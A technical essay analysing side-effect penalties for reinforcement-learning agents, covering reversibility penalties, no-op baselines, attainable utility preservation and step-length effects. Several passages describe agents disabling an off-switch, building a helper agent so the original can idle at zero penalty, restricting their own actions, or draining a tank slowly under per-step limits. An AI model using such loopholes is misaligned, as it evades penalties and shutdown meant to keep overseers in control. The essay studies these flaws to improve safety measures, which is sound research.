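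In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, h jumped when a box ended up against a wall. It also rose with changes that aren't damage. When the experimenters added a clock to the state, h rose at every step, though most of the jumps for broken vases remained visible. In a grid of tomato plants that lose 2% of their full moisture at each step without water, h rose as the plants dried out. The penalty as written would therefore count this drying against an agent that did nothing. Subtracting a running average from the change in h, as the experimenters did when they turned the tomato data into a reward signal, would remove such a steady drift.

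These are small experiments from 2019, and none of them varied the action list.

### A lamp with two copies of one switch

We can work out the effect of varying the list of actions from the paper's simplest example, a process with two states. Whatever the current state, the next state is the second with probability α and the first with probability 1 − α. Each run is equally likely to start in either state. For illustration, suppose the first state is a lamp being off, the second is the lamp being on, and the actions are "switch off" and "switch on".

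If T is minus the squared size of h, suitably scaled, the solution is short. Apart from a factor of 1/λ, h(s) is the probability that a run ends in s minus the probability that it starts there. For the lamp, this gives

h(on) − h(off) = (2α − 1)/λ

With one action for each state, a random agent has α = 1/2 and h is flat. Switching the lamp on therefore incurs no penalty, which is right because the robot can immediately switch it off again.

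Now the engineer lists "switch on" twice, once for each hand. Two of the three actions lead to "on", so α = 2/3 and h rises by 1/(3λ) when the lamp goes on. The largest possible rise is 1/λ, which occurs when α = 1 and the lamp can never go off again. The penalty for switching on the lamp is therefore a third of the penalty for an irreversible change, even though the robot can switch it off with a single action. With nine copies of "switch on", the penalty is 80% of that for an irreversible change.

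A cut-off like the one in the vase experiment can keep a small slope from being penalized. If the cut-off is half the rise for an irreversible change, two copies of "switch on" don't trigger the penalty, but four copies do.

Choosing the starting states differently doesn't solve the problem. Rahaman and colleagues point out that h is zero everywhere if runs start in the long-run proportions, which here are one-third off and two-thirds on. That would again remove the penalty for switching, with or without duplicates. But when α = 1 the long-run state is always "on", so h would also be flat for an irreversible change.

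Duplicates can even make the random policy demonic. Let the two states be a whole vase and a broken one, and let the actions be "knock" and "glue", with "glue" listed nine times, once for each of nine brands. A random agent now reaches the broken state with probability 1/10, and h falls by 0.8/λ when the vase breaks. The robot therefore gets no penalty for knocking the vase and nearly the full penalty for gluing it. The argument that random actions can't carry out an intricate repair assumes that the actions are small movements, so that a repair takes thousands of them. Here the robot can repair the vase with a single "glue" action.

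### Permanent damage and reversible moves

Without the glue, breaking the vase is permanent. Suppose each run starts with a whole vase, the robot chooses at random from the same menu at every step, and one pass through the nested menu counts as one step. The flat menu is the plain list of leave, lift and knock. With the same regulariser as for the lamp, the penalty for breaking the vase, in units of β/λ, comes out as follows:

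| Menu | Chance of breaking per step | Runs of 1 step | Runs of 5 steps | Runs of 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nested | 1/4 | 0.50 | 1.53 | 1.99 |
| Flat | 1/3 | 0.67 | 1.74 | 2.00 |
| "Knock" listed twice | 1/2 | 1.00 | 1.94 | 2.00 |

In one-step runs, the penalty is proportional to the chance of an accident, so it is twice as large under the last menu as under the first. In long runs, the random agent almost always breaks the vase eventually under any menu, so the difference disappears.

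A second regulariser, which subtracts the squared change in h at each step, removes the difference even in short runs. Rahaman and colleagues introduced it because the first one depends only on where runs start and end. In a chain of four states with three irreversible steps, the first regulariser gives h the values −1, 0, 0 and 1 (up to scale), so h does not increase at the middle step.

For states arranged in a line, the effect is easy to calculate. Let a be how often random runs go from one state to the next, and b how often they go back. The rise D between the two states maximises (a − b)·D − λ(a + b)·D², so

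D = (a − b) / (2λ(a + b))

A broken vase stays broken, so b = 0 and D = 1/(2λ), however small a is. Duplicating actions or nesting the menu therefore doesn't change this version of the penalty for permanent damage.

Reversible moves have no such protection. Suppose a robot in a long corridor has the actions "left" and "right", and runs are equally likely to start at any square. If the engineer lists "right" twice, the random robot steps right twice as often as left. Then a = 2b, and each step to the right raises h by 1/(6λ), a third as much as breaking a vase. The penalty for walking six squares to the right therefore equals the penalty for breaking two vases. This holds until the random runs are long enough for the robot's positions to become concentrated at the far end.

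### Equal weights over paths or policies

Giving equal weight to whole paths, rather than to single actions, corrects for nesting but not for duplicate actions. The nested menu has three paths (leave, touch then lift, touch then knock), and one breaks the vase, so the chance of breaking it is 1/3, as in the flat menu. Listing "knock" twice still raises that chance to 1/2.

Weighting all paths equally also makes the probability of an early action depend on which actions are listed later. Suppose a robot acts ten times and can leave, lift or knock the vase while it is whole. If the engineer lists only "wait" after the vase breaks, there are 2,047 possible paths. The vase stays whole in 1,024 of them, so it breaks in about 50%. If the engineer instead keeps all three actions on the list after the break, where they no longer do anything, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths and the vase breaks in 98%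 of them, nearly double the earlier probability.

"At random" has several meanings here, as it does in Bertrand's chord problem. Choosing uniformly at each step gives a 98% chance of knocking the vase over within ten steps, with either list. Rahaman and colleagues wanted an average over all policies, which gives a chance of 1/3 if we count only policies that always do the same thing in the same state, because one in three of those knocks the vase over and the others never do.

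With the nested menu, the chance of breaking the vase also depends on how we count policies. If a policy must specify whether to lift or knock even when it leaves the vase alone, there are four policies and one breaks the vase, so the chance is 1/4. If we merge the two policies that leave the vase alone, as Battigalli and colleagues do, the chance goes back to 1/3. *ICLR Rebuttals*, the replies to reviewers, justifies drawing actions instead of whole trajectories on the practical grounds that drawing uniformly from all trajectories is much harder.

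### Learning the order of events from the agent itself

In the later paper *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) use the learning agent's own runs instead of a random agent's, because a random agent may never reach the interesting parts of an environment. They show a neural network two observations from these runs in shuffled order and train it to tell which came first. If the network is confident about the order, the step between them is probably irreversible. One version of the method penalizes such steps, and another rejects the action and draws again until one looks reversible enough.

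The results were good on small tasks. In Google's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent trained with a standard algorithm tended to take the shortest path and spoil some grass, while the same agent with the penalty avoided all irreversible side effects. On a task in which a cart balances a pole, the version that rejects actions, given a suitable threshold, kept even a random agent from failing in trials of up to 50,000 steps.

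Grinsztajn and colleagues define the reversibility of an action as the highest probability, over all policies, of getting back to the earlier state. Listing an action more than once can't change this maximum. Their estimate of reversibility, however, depends on how the agent behaves, and therefore on the action list. They prove that if K further steps can undo an action, and the agent takes every action with probability at least ρ, the estimate is at least ρᴷ/2. An agent that explores by acting at random a fraction ε of the time has ρ = ε/|A|, where |A| is the number of listed actions.

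With ε = 0.1, three actions and K = 2, an estimate below 1/1,800 proves that two steps can't undo the action. Listing "knock" twice lowers this threshold to 1/3,200, and with a hundred entries it falls to one in two million. The threshold is only a bound, and the actual estimates may vary much less. But Grinsztajn and colleagues also need agents that aren't too predictable. They usually add a bonus for random-looking choices, and that bonus also depends on how many actions are listed.

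### Measured effects of redundant actions

Baram and colleagues tested how much duplicate actions weaken this kind of bonus. Their agent starts in the bottom right corner of a four-room maze, and the goal is at the top left. Its actions are up, left, down and n copies of "right". With n = 35, an agent that picks uniformly among the actions goes right 92% of the time and left less than 3% of the time.

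As n grew, an agent trained with the ordinary bonus stayed near its starting corner and stopped reaching the goal, while an agent with a bonus for varied next states still reached it. On simulated robots, the new bonus helped when rewards were rare and made little difference when they were frequent, presumably because agents then need less random exploration.

In *No Prior Mask*, Zhong, Yang and Zhao (2024) repeated the maze test with 1, 8, 16 and 32 copies, using five random seeds for each. With more copies, a standard agent learned more slowly or failed altogether, and Baram and colleagues' agent also did worse when there were many copies. The new method, which first learns which actions to merge and then trains on the shortened list, learned quickly in all four cases.

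An action list can contain duplicates even if no entry is repeated. In another of the environments that Zhong and colleagues used, "pick up" duplicates the no-op unless an object is in front of the agent. In a third, the agent switches several thrusters on or off, and opposite thrusters cancel out. With four thrusters at right angles, there are 16 actions but only nine different movements, counting staying still. Four actions leave the agent where it is, so an agent that chooses uniformly among actions stays still with probability 1/4, compared with 1/9 if it chose uniformly among movements.

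These experiments all measured how well agents learn a task, and none trained an h or penalized side effects. But they show that choosing uniformly at random from a realistic list of actions can produce some effects much more often than others, and h is learned from runs of such choices.

### Equal weight on next states

The obvious fix is to have the random agent choose uniformly among the states it can reach next. The lamp then has two next states no matter how many switches the engineer lists, so α stays at 1/2 and h stays flat. The vase also keeps the same three next states with or without the duplicate of "knock".

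The repair fails with the nested menu. Choosing "touch" puts the robot in a new state, in which it has decided to touch the vase but has not decided how. If it chooses with equal probability among the options at each stage, the probability of knocking is therefore 1/4 again.

How the description lists chance outcomes can also matter. Suppose a knocked vase shatters into one of eight equally likely patterns, and the description lists all eight. A policy that makes all ten possible next states equally likely then knocks the vase over 80% of the time. Baram and colleagues split their bonus into one part for how unpredictable an action's own result is and another for how much that result differs from what the policy does on average. They keep only the second part. The policy that maximizes that part alone knocks the vase over with probability 1/3, however many patterns the description distinguishes.

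As in the earlier example of the fly, this works only if both hands have exactly the same effects. Baram and colleagues acknowledge that comparing next states directly requires a suitable measure of distance between states. They avoid needing one by asking whether an observer who sees the next state could tell which action led there, but the answer still depends on what the observer sees.

Zhong and colleagues merge two actions if the relative entropy between their next-state distributions is below an explicit threshold. They found that their method worked well with thresholds between 0.05 and 0.5. If the left hand scares off the fly half the time and the right hand 30% of the time, the relative entropy is about 0.09. At a threshold of 0.05, the two knocks count as separate actions, and choosing evenly among the actions breaks the vase with probability 1/2. At a threshold of 0.1, the knocks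 merge and the probability falls to 1/3.

A theorem in the same paper bounds the value lost by merging a group of actions, but the bound is loose. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, no policy can have a value above 10, yet the bound on the loss is about 28 at a threshold of 0.05. The bound doesn't help in choosing between workable thresholds.

### Counting the ways an agent could have moved

Physical movements might provide a list of actions that no engineer has to write. The same idea appears in philosophical work on the distinction between making something happen and allowing it. Jonathan Bennett, in *Negation and Abstention* (1993), compares two stories about a vehicle on a slope above a cliff. In the first, a man makes the vehicle crash by pushing it so that it rolls over the edge. In the second, the vehicle is already rolling, and he allows the crash by not putting a rock in its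 way.

Bennett explains the difference by considering all the ways the man could have moved at that moment, including staying still. In the first story, only a tiny proportion of these movements would have led to the crash. In the second, nearly all would have, since only a few dozen kinds of push or kick would have got the rock into place. An agent makes an outcome happen if few of its possible movements would have led to it, and allows the outcome if most would have. A penalty with random movement as its baseline would separate making from allowing in much the same way.

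"Few" and "most" require a way to measure sets of movements. Bennett grants that he can't count the movements, because there are infinitely many on each side. Instead, he gives two descriptions of a movement the same share of the space if they are equally specific, and he thinks that space and time, unlike colours, have an agreed measure of specificity. To compare the sets in the second story, he pairs every movement that would have placed the rock with a near miss, such as the same kick aimed slightly to one side. The near misses take up as much of the space as the movements that would have placed the rock, and they are only a small part of the movements that let the vehicle crash.

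Fiona Woollard, in *Most Ways I could Move*, argues that this procedure can yield contradictions, making one set both larger and smaller than another. She defends the general approach but replaces the procedure with a mathematical measure. Different measures can still give different shares, as side length and volume did for the factory's cubes. The top half of a hand's range of speeds covers three-quarters of its range of kinetic energies. This is not a serious problem for Bennett, because he needs only a very uneven split, and a moderate change of measure rarely reverses one. But a penalty proportional to the share would change with every change of measure.

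One of the counterexamples Woollard discusses also involves duplicate actions. An almost paralysed man can leave his finger where it is, press it down, or press it down further, and either press calls a nurse. Two of his three possible movements call the nurse, so by Bennett's count he merely allows the call. That seems wrong for the same reason as in the case of the lamp's extra switch. Woollard thinks the solution is a more careful account of which movements count as possible.

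It is also doubtful whether the share of movements should carry any moral weight. In Sepielli's reconstruction of the argument in *How to Challenge Common-Sense Morality*, Bennett held that harming someone is no worse just because few of the other movements one could have made would have had the same result. He concluded that doing harm is, other things being equal, no worse than allowing it. If he is right, a penalty that depends on the share of movements depends on something morally neutral.

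The most common objection to Bennett's account concerns keeping still. Henry sits in a sealed room with fine metallic dust in the air. If he doesn't move for two minutes, the dust settles and closes an electric circuit, and any movement prevents this. Almost none of the ways he could move would close the circuit, so on Bennett's account Henry makes it close by sitting there. Most people think he only allows it to close. Bennett stands by his answer and asks us to imagine Henry sweating and straining to keep still because he wants the circuit to close.

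h would treat a robot in Henry's place the same way. Suppose the circuit can never open again and, in at least a few training runs, a robot acting at random sat still long enough to close it. The second regulariser then gives a robot that does nothing the full penalty for an irreversible change when the circuit closes, the same as for smashing a vase. Anyone who thinks standing still should never be penalised needs a baseline that treats the no-op differently from every other action on the list.

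## The no-op baseline: attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) compares every action with the no-op, so the no-op always has a penalty of zero. A robot that, like Henry, let the circuit close by sitting still would therefore get no penalty. AUP compares what the agent could still achieve after each action, rather than the resulting states of the room. The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, which are extra reward functions used only to measure impact.

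### The penalty and its scale

Turner and colleagues define the penalty as

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the value of action a under auxiliary goal i, assuming that the agent pursues that goal as well as possible from the next step on.

The vase example uses three auxiliary goals, each of which gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends with the vase in a particular condition. The discount factor is 0.9. A robot holding the vase can keep holding it, put it back or smash it.

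| Auxiliary goal | Leave (no-op) | Lift | Knock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vase whole | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Vase in the gripper | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Vase in pieces | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Penalty | 0 | 1 | 20 |

Lifting gets a small penalty because it makes one goal easier to achieve. AUP penalizes gains as well as losses to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown. Avoiding shutdown makes an agent better able to achieve almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it.

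Q-values can be large or small for reasons unrelated to impact, so Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by a scale:

scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

penalized reward = r(s, a) − β · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

In the example, the scale is 10 + 9 + 9 = 28, so the scaled penalty is 0.04 for lifting and 0.71 for knocking. Suppose, as before, clearing the table earns 1 by knocking and 0.8 by lifting. At β = 0.67, the default in the paper's experiments, lifting scores 0.78 and knocking scores 0.52, so the robot lifts the vase.

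The designer can instead divide the penalty by that of some mild action. Turner's 2018 version of AUP used a device that makes one paperclip when the agent sends it a signal. The penalty for sending the signal was the unit of impact, and the agent had a budget of N units. The agent's original utility lay between 0 and 1, and each action subtracted its penalty divided by this budget. The agent would therefore never take an action whose penalty exceeded the budget.

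An agent could cheat by making paperclips more impactful, which would enlarge the unit. Turner therefore proposed a prohibitive penalty of 1.01 for any action the agent expects to have this effect. He also suggested taking the smallest non-zero penalty among 50 similar actions, in case one of them was unusually disruptive. Listing one of the 50 twice doesn't change the smallest value.

The scaled penalty depends heavily on which action the designer uses as the mild one. If it is lifting the vase, the scaled penalty for knocking is 20 instead of 0.71, and the designer has to choose β again.

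### Why duplicate actions change nothing

Suppose an engineer rewrites the action list by renaming some actions and listing others several times. Let f map each new entry to the old action with the same effects. If every old action has at least one entry, the new no-op maps to the old one, and copies of an action earn the same auxiliary rewards, then the penalty stays the same.

1. In the old description, Qᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Qᵢ(s′, b), where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over actions b.
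2. Give each new entry a′ the value Qᵢ(s, f(a′)). The new list then contains the same values as the old one, some of them more than once, so its maximum is the same.
3. These values therefore satisfy the equation for the new list. For γ below 1 that equation has only one solution, so they are the correct values.
4. Every term in the penalty and in the scale is unchanged.

For the goal of keeping the vase whole, the maximum of 10, 10 and 0 is 10, and adding another 0 doesn't change it.

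The penalty does respond to new abilities. If the robot gains a "glue" action that repairs the vase in one step, the penalty for knocking falls from 20 to 2.9. Listing nine brands of glue has no further effect, whereas it reversed the penalty based on the arrow of time.

The proof applies to exact values, but a learning agent has only estimates. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, agents acted at random for the first 4,000 episodes of training. Duplicate actions would have changed which states the agents visited, and therefore how accurate their estimates were after a fixed amount of training, but not the values the estimates converge to.

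The condition on auxiliary rewards also has an exception. The paper's definition allows these rewards to depend on the action as well as the state. If a designer draws a separate random number between 0 and 1 for each state-action pair, two copies of an action get different draws. A copy of the no-op would then have an expected penalty of 1/3 per auxiliary goal, because that is the average distance between two such numbers. This did not happen in the experiments, which used one random number per state.

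Turner and colleagues prove an invariance result, but it covers changes to rewards, not changes to actions. If every auxiliary reward is multiplied by a positive constant c and increased by b, the penalty is multiplied by c, and dividing by a mild action's penalty cancels c. Under the other scale, adding a constant changes the scaled penalty. Adding 1 to every reward in the vase example raises the scale from 28 to 58 and lowers the scaled penalty for knocking from 0.71 to 0.34.

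### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in 2019 in five small gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid:

- Options: pushing a crate into a corner, where it gets stuck.
- Damage: bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- Correction: disabling an off-switch that would otherwise end the episode after two steps.
- Offset: rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back.
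- Interference: stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

The agents could move in four directions or stand still. They earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square or, in Offset, for rescuing the vase. The experimenters subtracted 2 from a hidden score when the side effect occurred. Each trial used 30 randomly drawn auxiliary goals. Most agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment. "Model-free AUP" learned without a model and compared each action with a single no-op.

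| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Model-free AUP | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting state as baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, "never having acted" as baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
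| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Most of the failures come from the choice of baseline or from ignoring gains. Using the starting state as the baseline again gives the agent a reason to interfere, here by stopping the pallet, and using "never having acted" again gives it a reason to return the vase to the belt. An agent penalized only for losses disables the off-switch, since staying on incurs no penalty.

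Relative reachability combined the "never having acted" baseline with a penalty on losses only. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used AUP's design choices, but they didn't run that version. Krakovna and colleagues compared relative reachability and AUP under the same baselines, in three gridworlds of their own. Both measures avoided the side effects when the baseline was a no-op at the current step.

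Model-free AUP fails Correction because its Q-values are calculated using the best later action, which is also why duplicating actions doesn't change the penalty. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives 1 for every step on which the agent is switched on. If the agent does nothing now, its best later action is to disable the switch at the next step, which the penalty should discourage. The Q-value after the no-op is calculated as if the agent will do this, so disabling the switch immediately gains only one step's reward, and the penalty is 1. Compared with being shut down, the gain would be 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the paper's discount factor of 0.996.

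The full version of AUP passes because it compares longer stretches of inaction. One branch starts with the action and continues with no-ops until step nine, and the other consists only of no-ops. In the second branch the agent is off by step nine, so the difference is large. This fix is also invariant under duplication, because it adds only no-ops. But it makes the penalty depend much more on what the no-op does, since both branches are now almost entirely no-ops.

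### When doing nothing is the dangerous option

In the gridworlds, standing still was the only plausible no-op. Other settings may have several candidates, or no safe one. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. At any point, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

Their example uses a penalty on losses. AUP can do worse because it also penalizes gains. Suppose one auxiliary goal gives 1 for every step with an undamaged car and another gives 1 for every step with coffee in the cup. If a single step without steering crashes the car and spills the coffee, the no-op has values of 0 and 0. Careful steering has values of 10 and 10, for a penalty of 20. Steering while spilling the coffee has values of 10 and 0, for a penalty of 10. If the designer instead makes "follow the road" the no-op, the penalty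 is 0 for careful steering and 10 for spilling the coffee, as it should be.

Longer stretches of inaction don't solve the problem. Turner and colleagues compare the branches at a single later moment. By then the car may be in the ditch in both branches, in which case the penalty is zero whether or not the coffee spills. Krakovna and colleagues compare the branches at every later moment. Steering then delays the crash by a step or so, which counts as an impact, so the agent is penalized again at every bend. A comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a post about agents that build other agents, describes this effect and calls it a general problem that needs fixing.

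Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as a better baseline, but note that such a policy is hard to define without referring to the task. Lindner and colleagues consider having experts write a safe default policy, which takes time and isn't always feasible. In 2021 they regarded safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem that had to be solved before anyone could use impact penalties for such tasks.

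It can also be wrong to assume that the agent will do nothing after its action. Lindner and colleagues discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping, after which a draught could knock over a vase. The penalty for opening the door includes the broken vase, because the comparison assumes that the robot then does nothing. Closing the door behind it saves the vase but doesn't reduce the penalty.

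### One arm, two meanings of zero

The no-op can also change by accident when someone rewrites the action list. Imagine a robot arm holding a vase above a stone floor. In one encoding, each command is a torque, and zero means "no torque", so the arm goes limp and the vase falls. In another, each command is a change in target position, and zero means "hold position". Assume that both encodings allow the same movements. An engineer who always marks zero as the no-op then gets two very different penalties from the same three auxiliary goals:

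| Action | Penalty if the no-op is "hold position" | Penalty if the no-op is "no torque" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold the vase | 0 | 21 |
| Set it down gently | 1 | 20 |
| Let it fall | 21 | 0 |

This is consistent with the proof, which requires the new no-op to have the same effects as the old one. Renaming actions leaves AUP unchanged only if the no-op label stays with the same physical behaviour.

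Krakovna and colleagues define the no-op as the action that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. This definition doesn't depend on how the actions are encoded, but it can still give an unsafe baseline. In the arm example, the no-op lets the arm go limp, unless the arm has brakes that lock when the power is off.

The nested menu raises a similar problem, because AUP needs a no-op in every state, including the middle one, where the robot has chosen "touch" and its hand is already at the vase. Assume that the extra choice takes no time, so that we can simply add the unscaled penalties of the two stages:

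| Menu | Total penalty for lifting | Total penalty for knocking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat menu | 1 | 20 |
| Nested, no-op in the middle is "withdraw the hand" | 3 | 22 |
| Nested, no-op in the middle is "lift" | 2 | 23 |
| Nested, no-op in the middle is "knock" | 23 | 2 |

The first two nested versions come close to the flat menu. The extra 2 is the penalty for "touch", which gives the robot a head start on two of the goals. The last version reverses the result. It is plausible because, if the robot's hand is already swinging towards the vase, doing nothing lets the swing continue.

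For AUP, then, nesting is harmless if the designer gives the middle state a no-op with the same effect as leaving the vase alone.

### Baselines that are not on the action list

A designer can avoid choosing which action to mark as the no-op by taking the baseline from outside the list of actions. Armstrong and Levinstein's early proposal, *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), uses the world in which the AI is never turned on. A signal activates the AI, and there is a small chance that something interrupts the signal. The impact is low if the world where the signal arrives is not too different from the world where it doesn't. Recoding the arm's commands or nesting its menu doesn't change the baseline, because the AI isn't running in that world.

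An agent that is switched on and does nothing can affect the world very differently from one that is never switched on. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings. They also mention an agent that takes over a moving car from a human driver. If the agent then does nothing, the car has no driver. If the agent had never been switched on, the human would presumably have kept driving, which is a much better baseline.

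But this baseline is a form of "never having acted", so it has the same drawback as in the Offset test.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends AUP to agents that can't observe the whole state of the world. Its no-op is purely symbolic, an imaginary action that leaves the world unchanged and that the agent can't choose. The agent can only act, wait for a human's decision, or shut off. The penalty is the average change in what the agent expects from each auxiliary goal, relative to before it acted.

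This baseline also doesn't depend on how anyone encodes the real actions. It would even work well for a single step on the winding road, because in the frozen world the car is on the road and the coffee is in the cup, so spilling gets a penalty and careful steering doesn't. But freezing the world means using the previous state as the baseline, so changes that would have happened anyway count against the agent, as in the sushi example. This matters little in Nayebi's one-round game.

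A human can also supply the baseline. Marklund and colleagues report a 2021 proposal by Vanessa Kosoy for agents that can hand over any decision to a person. It compares the agent's performance with the expected performance of an agent that always hands over. In the car, this would mean a human driver at every bend. Marklund and colleagues consider this baseline closely related to their own, the world without the agent, which they use to judge performance rather than to define a penalty.

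### When the agent changes its own options

The AUP penalty depends on what the agent could do later, so the agent can change its future penalties by changing its future options. Stuart Armstrong illustrated this with a robot on a grid. The robot gets a reward r the first time it stands on a blue button. The only auxiliary goal gives p for standing on a red button. At n steps from the red button, the attainable utility is pγⁿ, so moving from n to m steps away has a penalty of p|γⁿ − γᵐ|.

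The direct route to the blue button takes eight steps and passes within three steps of the red one. A detour of 46 steps stays at least seven steps away from the red button. If the robot can disable its own "south" action for 31 turns without using up any time, doing so incurs a single penalty of p(γ⁷ − γ³⁴), because the robot can't reach the red button without going south. Walking past the red button then makes no difference to how soon the robot could press it, so the direct route incurs no further penalties.

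With γ = 0.9, r = 2 and p = 1, the direct route totals 0.36 and the detour −0.86. Disabling "south" and then taking the direct route totals 0.41, so the robot restricts itself. Its own goal doesn't involve pressing the red button, so the restriction affects only the hypothetical robot in the Q-values, which pursues the auxiliary goal.

Armstrong called this time inconsistency, since an agent with consistent aims shouldn't benefit from restricting its own actions. But the size of the effect depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the direct route totals 1.77 and self-restriction only 1.62, so the robot doesn't restrict itself.

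One reply to Armstrong was that AUP gives the agent an ordinary reward function, and agents that maximize one are normally consistent. The inconsistency appears only because the model leaves out the ability to disable actions. If the designer adds a state variable that records whether "south" works, the agent is formally consistent again. But its reward now depends on that variable, which is still undesirable.

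Armstrong came to a similar view in a follow-up. Removing "south" from the action list and adding a state in which "south" does nothing are two descriptions of almost the same situation. The agent behaves the same in both, but it counts as inconsistent only in the first.

Disabling "south" leaves the robot unable to reach the red button for 31 turns. AUP is supposed to respond to lost abilities, so this is not a redescription in the sense that matters for invariance. The defect is that AUP can penalize one large loss less than repeatedly moving closer and further away.

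An agent can also exploit the no-op by building a second agent. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* points out that the first agent can then choose the no-op forever. In a deterministic world, the actual state then always matches the baseline state, so the penalty is zero whatever the second agent does.

A commenter replied that comparing longer stretches of inaction would reveal, when the first agent builds the second, what the second will do. That works only if the second agent's activities affect at least one auxiliary goal, which the designer can try to ensure. The response was that building the second agent might still have a smaller penalty than any other useful action.

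### Refusing, ending the turn, or asking

Recent work still uses a designated no-op. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares each action with the no-op at the same step. Overman and Bayati (2026) also designate a baseline action for language-model agents.

For such agents, "doing nothing" can mean several things. Naiff and Goel suggest outputting an empty string. An agent could also refuse, end its turn, or ask the user a question, and each has different consequences. In Nayebi's system, the component with the highest priority gives +1 for waiting for the human and −1 for either shutting off or acting without permission.

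Suppose a user asks an agent to tell Alex that a meeting is off, and the address book contains two people called Alex. The only auxiliary goal is that the right Alex gets the news. Let the probability of this be 0.9 if the agent asks which Alex the user means and 0.5 if it guesses. The probability is also 0.5 if the agent refuses, because the user may forget to send the message, and 0.1 if it silently ends its turn, because the user will assume that the message went out. The penalty for guessing is then 0.4 if the no-op is asking, 0 if it is refusing, and 0.4 if it is silently ending the turn. In the first case guessing is penalized for making the right Alex less likely to get the news, and in the last case for making it more likely.

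Asking looks like the best baseline here, but it requires an estimate of what happens after the agent asks, and the agent's own history may contain few examples of asking. *Small agents should know what their tools do* cites earlier work that attributes guessing to next-token training, which teaches a model to fill in a missing detail instead of asking for it. In the paper's own tests with ambiguous contacts, none of the trained models learned to ask.

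Ending the turn has a further problem if the agent has left something unfinished or running. An agent that deletes an old database table and ends its turn before loading the replacement leaves a website broken. If an agent has launched a script that keeps sending emails, the emails continue after it ends its turn. The no-op is then much like that of an agent that has built a helper, and a penalty that starts counting only when the turn ends would miss the emails.

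## Time steps: what happens when one action is cut into many

Shorter time steps cause AUP more trouble than duplicate actions or nested menus do. In 2018 Turner claimed that the formula works no matter how finely one divides the agent's behaviour into actions. He was answering the worry that almost any way of dividing it would make the penalty too lenient. His answer relies on the triangle inequality, by which going from x to z through y is never shorter than going directly.

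### The triangle inequality argument

The 2018 version of AUP scores a whole plan, such as opening a door, walking across the room and sitting down. The penalty for walking compares a future in which the robot opens the door, walks and then waits with one of equal length in which it opens the door and then waits. Let q₀ be the attainable utility for one auxiliary goal at the end of the plan if the robot waits throughout, q₁ if it opens the door and then waits, q₂ if it also walks, and q₃ if it also sits down. The plan's total penalty for this goal is |q₁ − q₀| + |q₂ − q₁| + |q₃ − q₂|.

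1. Cut the walk into two halves, and let m be the attainable utility if the robot stops halfway.
2. The term |q₂ − q₁| becomes |m − q₁| + |q₂ − m|.
3. By the triangle inequality, the new sum is at least as large as the old term.
4. The same holds for every further cut and every auxiliary goal, so the total can only rise or stay the same.

A designer who has found a step length that gives sensible penalties can therefore shorten the steps without making the penalty more lenient. But the argument doesn't show that the current steps are short enough, and lengthening them can lower the total penalty.

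Turner also assumed that the attainable utilities stay fixed when the steps get shorter, which doesn't happen automatically. In the 2018 version, attainable utility is the most the agent could achieve over the next m steps. Suppose m is 10, the auxiliary goal is to touch an intact vase, and the vase is five seconds' walk away. With one-second steps, throwing a ball at the vase and breaking it lowers attainable utility from 1 to 0. With tenth-of-a-second steps, the agent looks only one second ahead and can't reach the vase in that time. Attainable utility is then 0 with or without the throw, so the penalty disappears.

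The argument fails for another reason in the 2019 version, which compares an action with a single no-op. The result of one action is no longer the baseline for the next. In the off-switch example, the penalty for disabling the switch was only one step's reward. If each step is a tenth as long and earns a tenth of the reward, that penalty falls from 1 to 0.1.

### A walk out and back

Suppose a robot's attainable utility for some goal falls by 1 for every metre the robot is from its charger. The robot walks d metres from the charger and comes back. If the whole trip is one action, the penalty is 0 (ignoring the time the trip takes), because the robot ends up where it would have been if it had done nothing. If each metre is a separate action, the total penalty is 2d. The steps away from the charger add up to d. The steps back also add up to d, because the no-op is now to stand still away from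 the charger, and AUP penalizes gains as well as losses.

Two actions, "walk out" and "walk back", give a total of 2d, and cutting them into shorter steps adds nothing as long as the robot doesn't reverse direction during either one. If the robot walks five metres each way and its body rocks back and forth by a centimetre 500 times during the trip, steps short enough to register the rocking raise the total from 10 to 20.

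Strictly speaking, this is more than a redescription, because the robot with one-metre steps gains the option of stopping at the far end. Without that option, the difference vanishes. The robot can only carry on when it is halfway, so carrying on is also the no-op there, and its penalty is 0. With the discount corrected, the first small step gets exactly the penalty of the original action. AUP is therefore invariant under time refinement in this strict sense, but in practice engineers shorten time steps so that an agent can change course sooner.

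### Limits per step and limits on the total

A change of size 1 made in ten steps of 0.1 stays below a limit of 0.5 per step but exceeds a limit of 0.5 on the total. A robot can therefore empty a water tank without exceeding the per-step limit if it drains the tank slowly, and with shorter steps it can do so faster. The cut-off that Rahaman and colleagues applied to rises in h has the same weakness.

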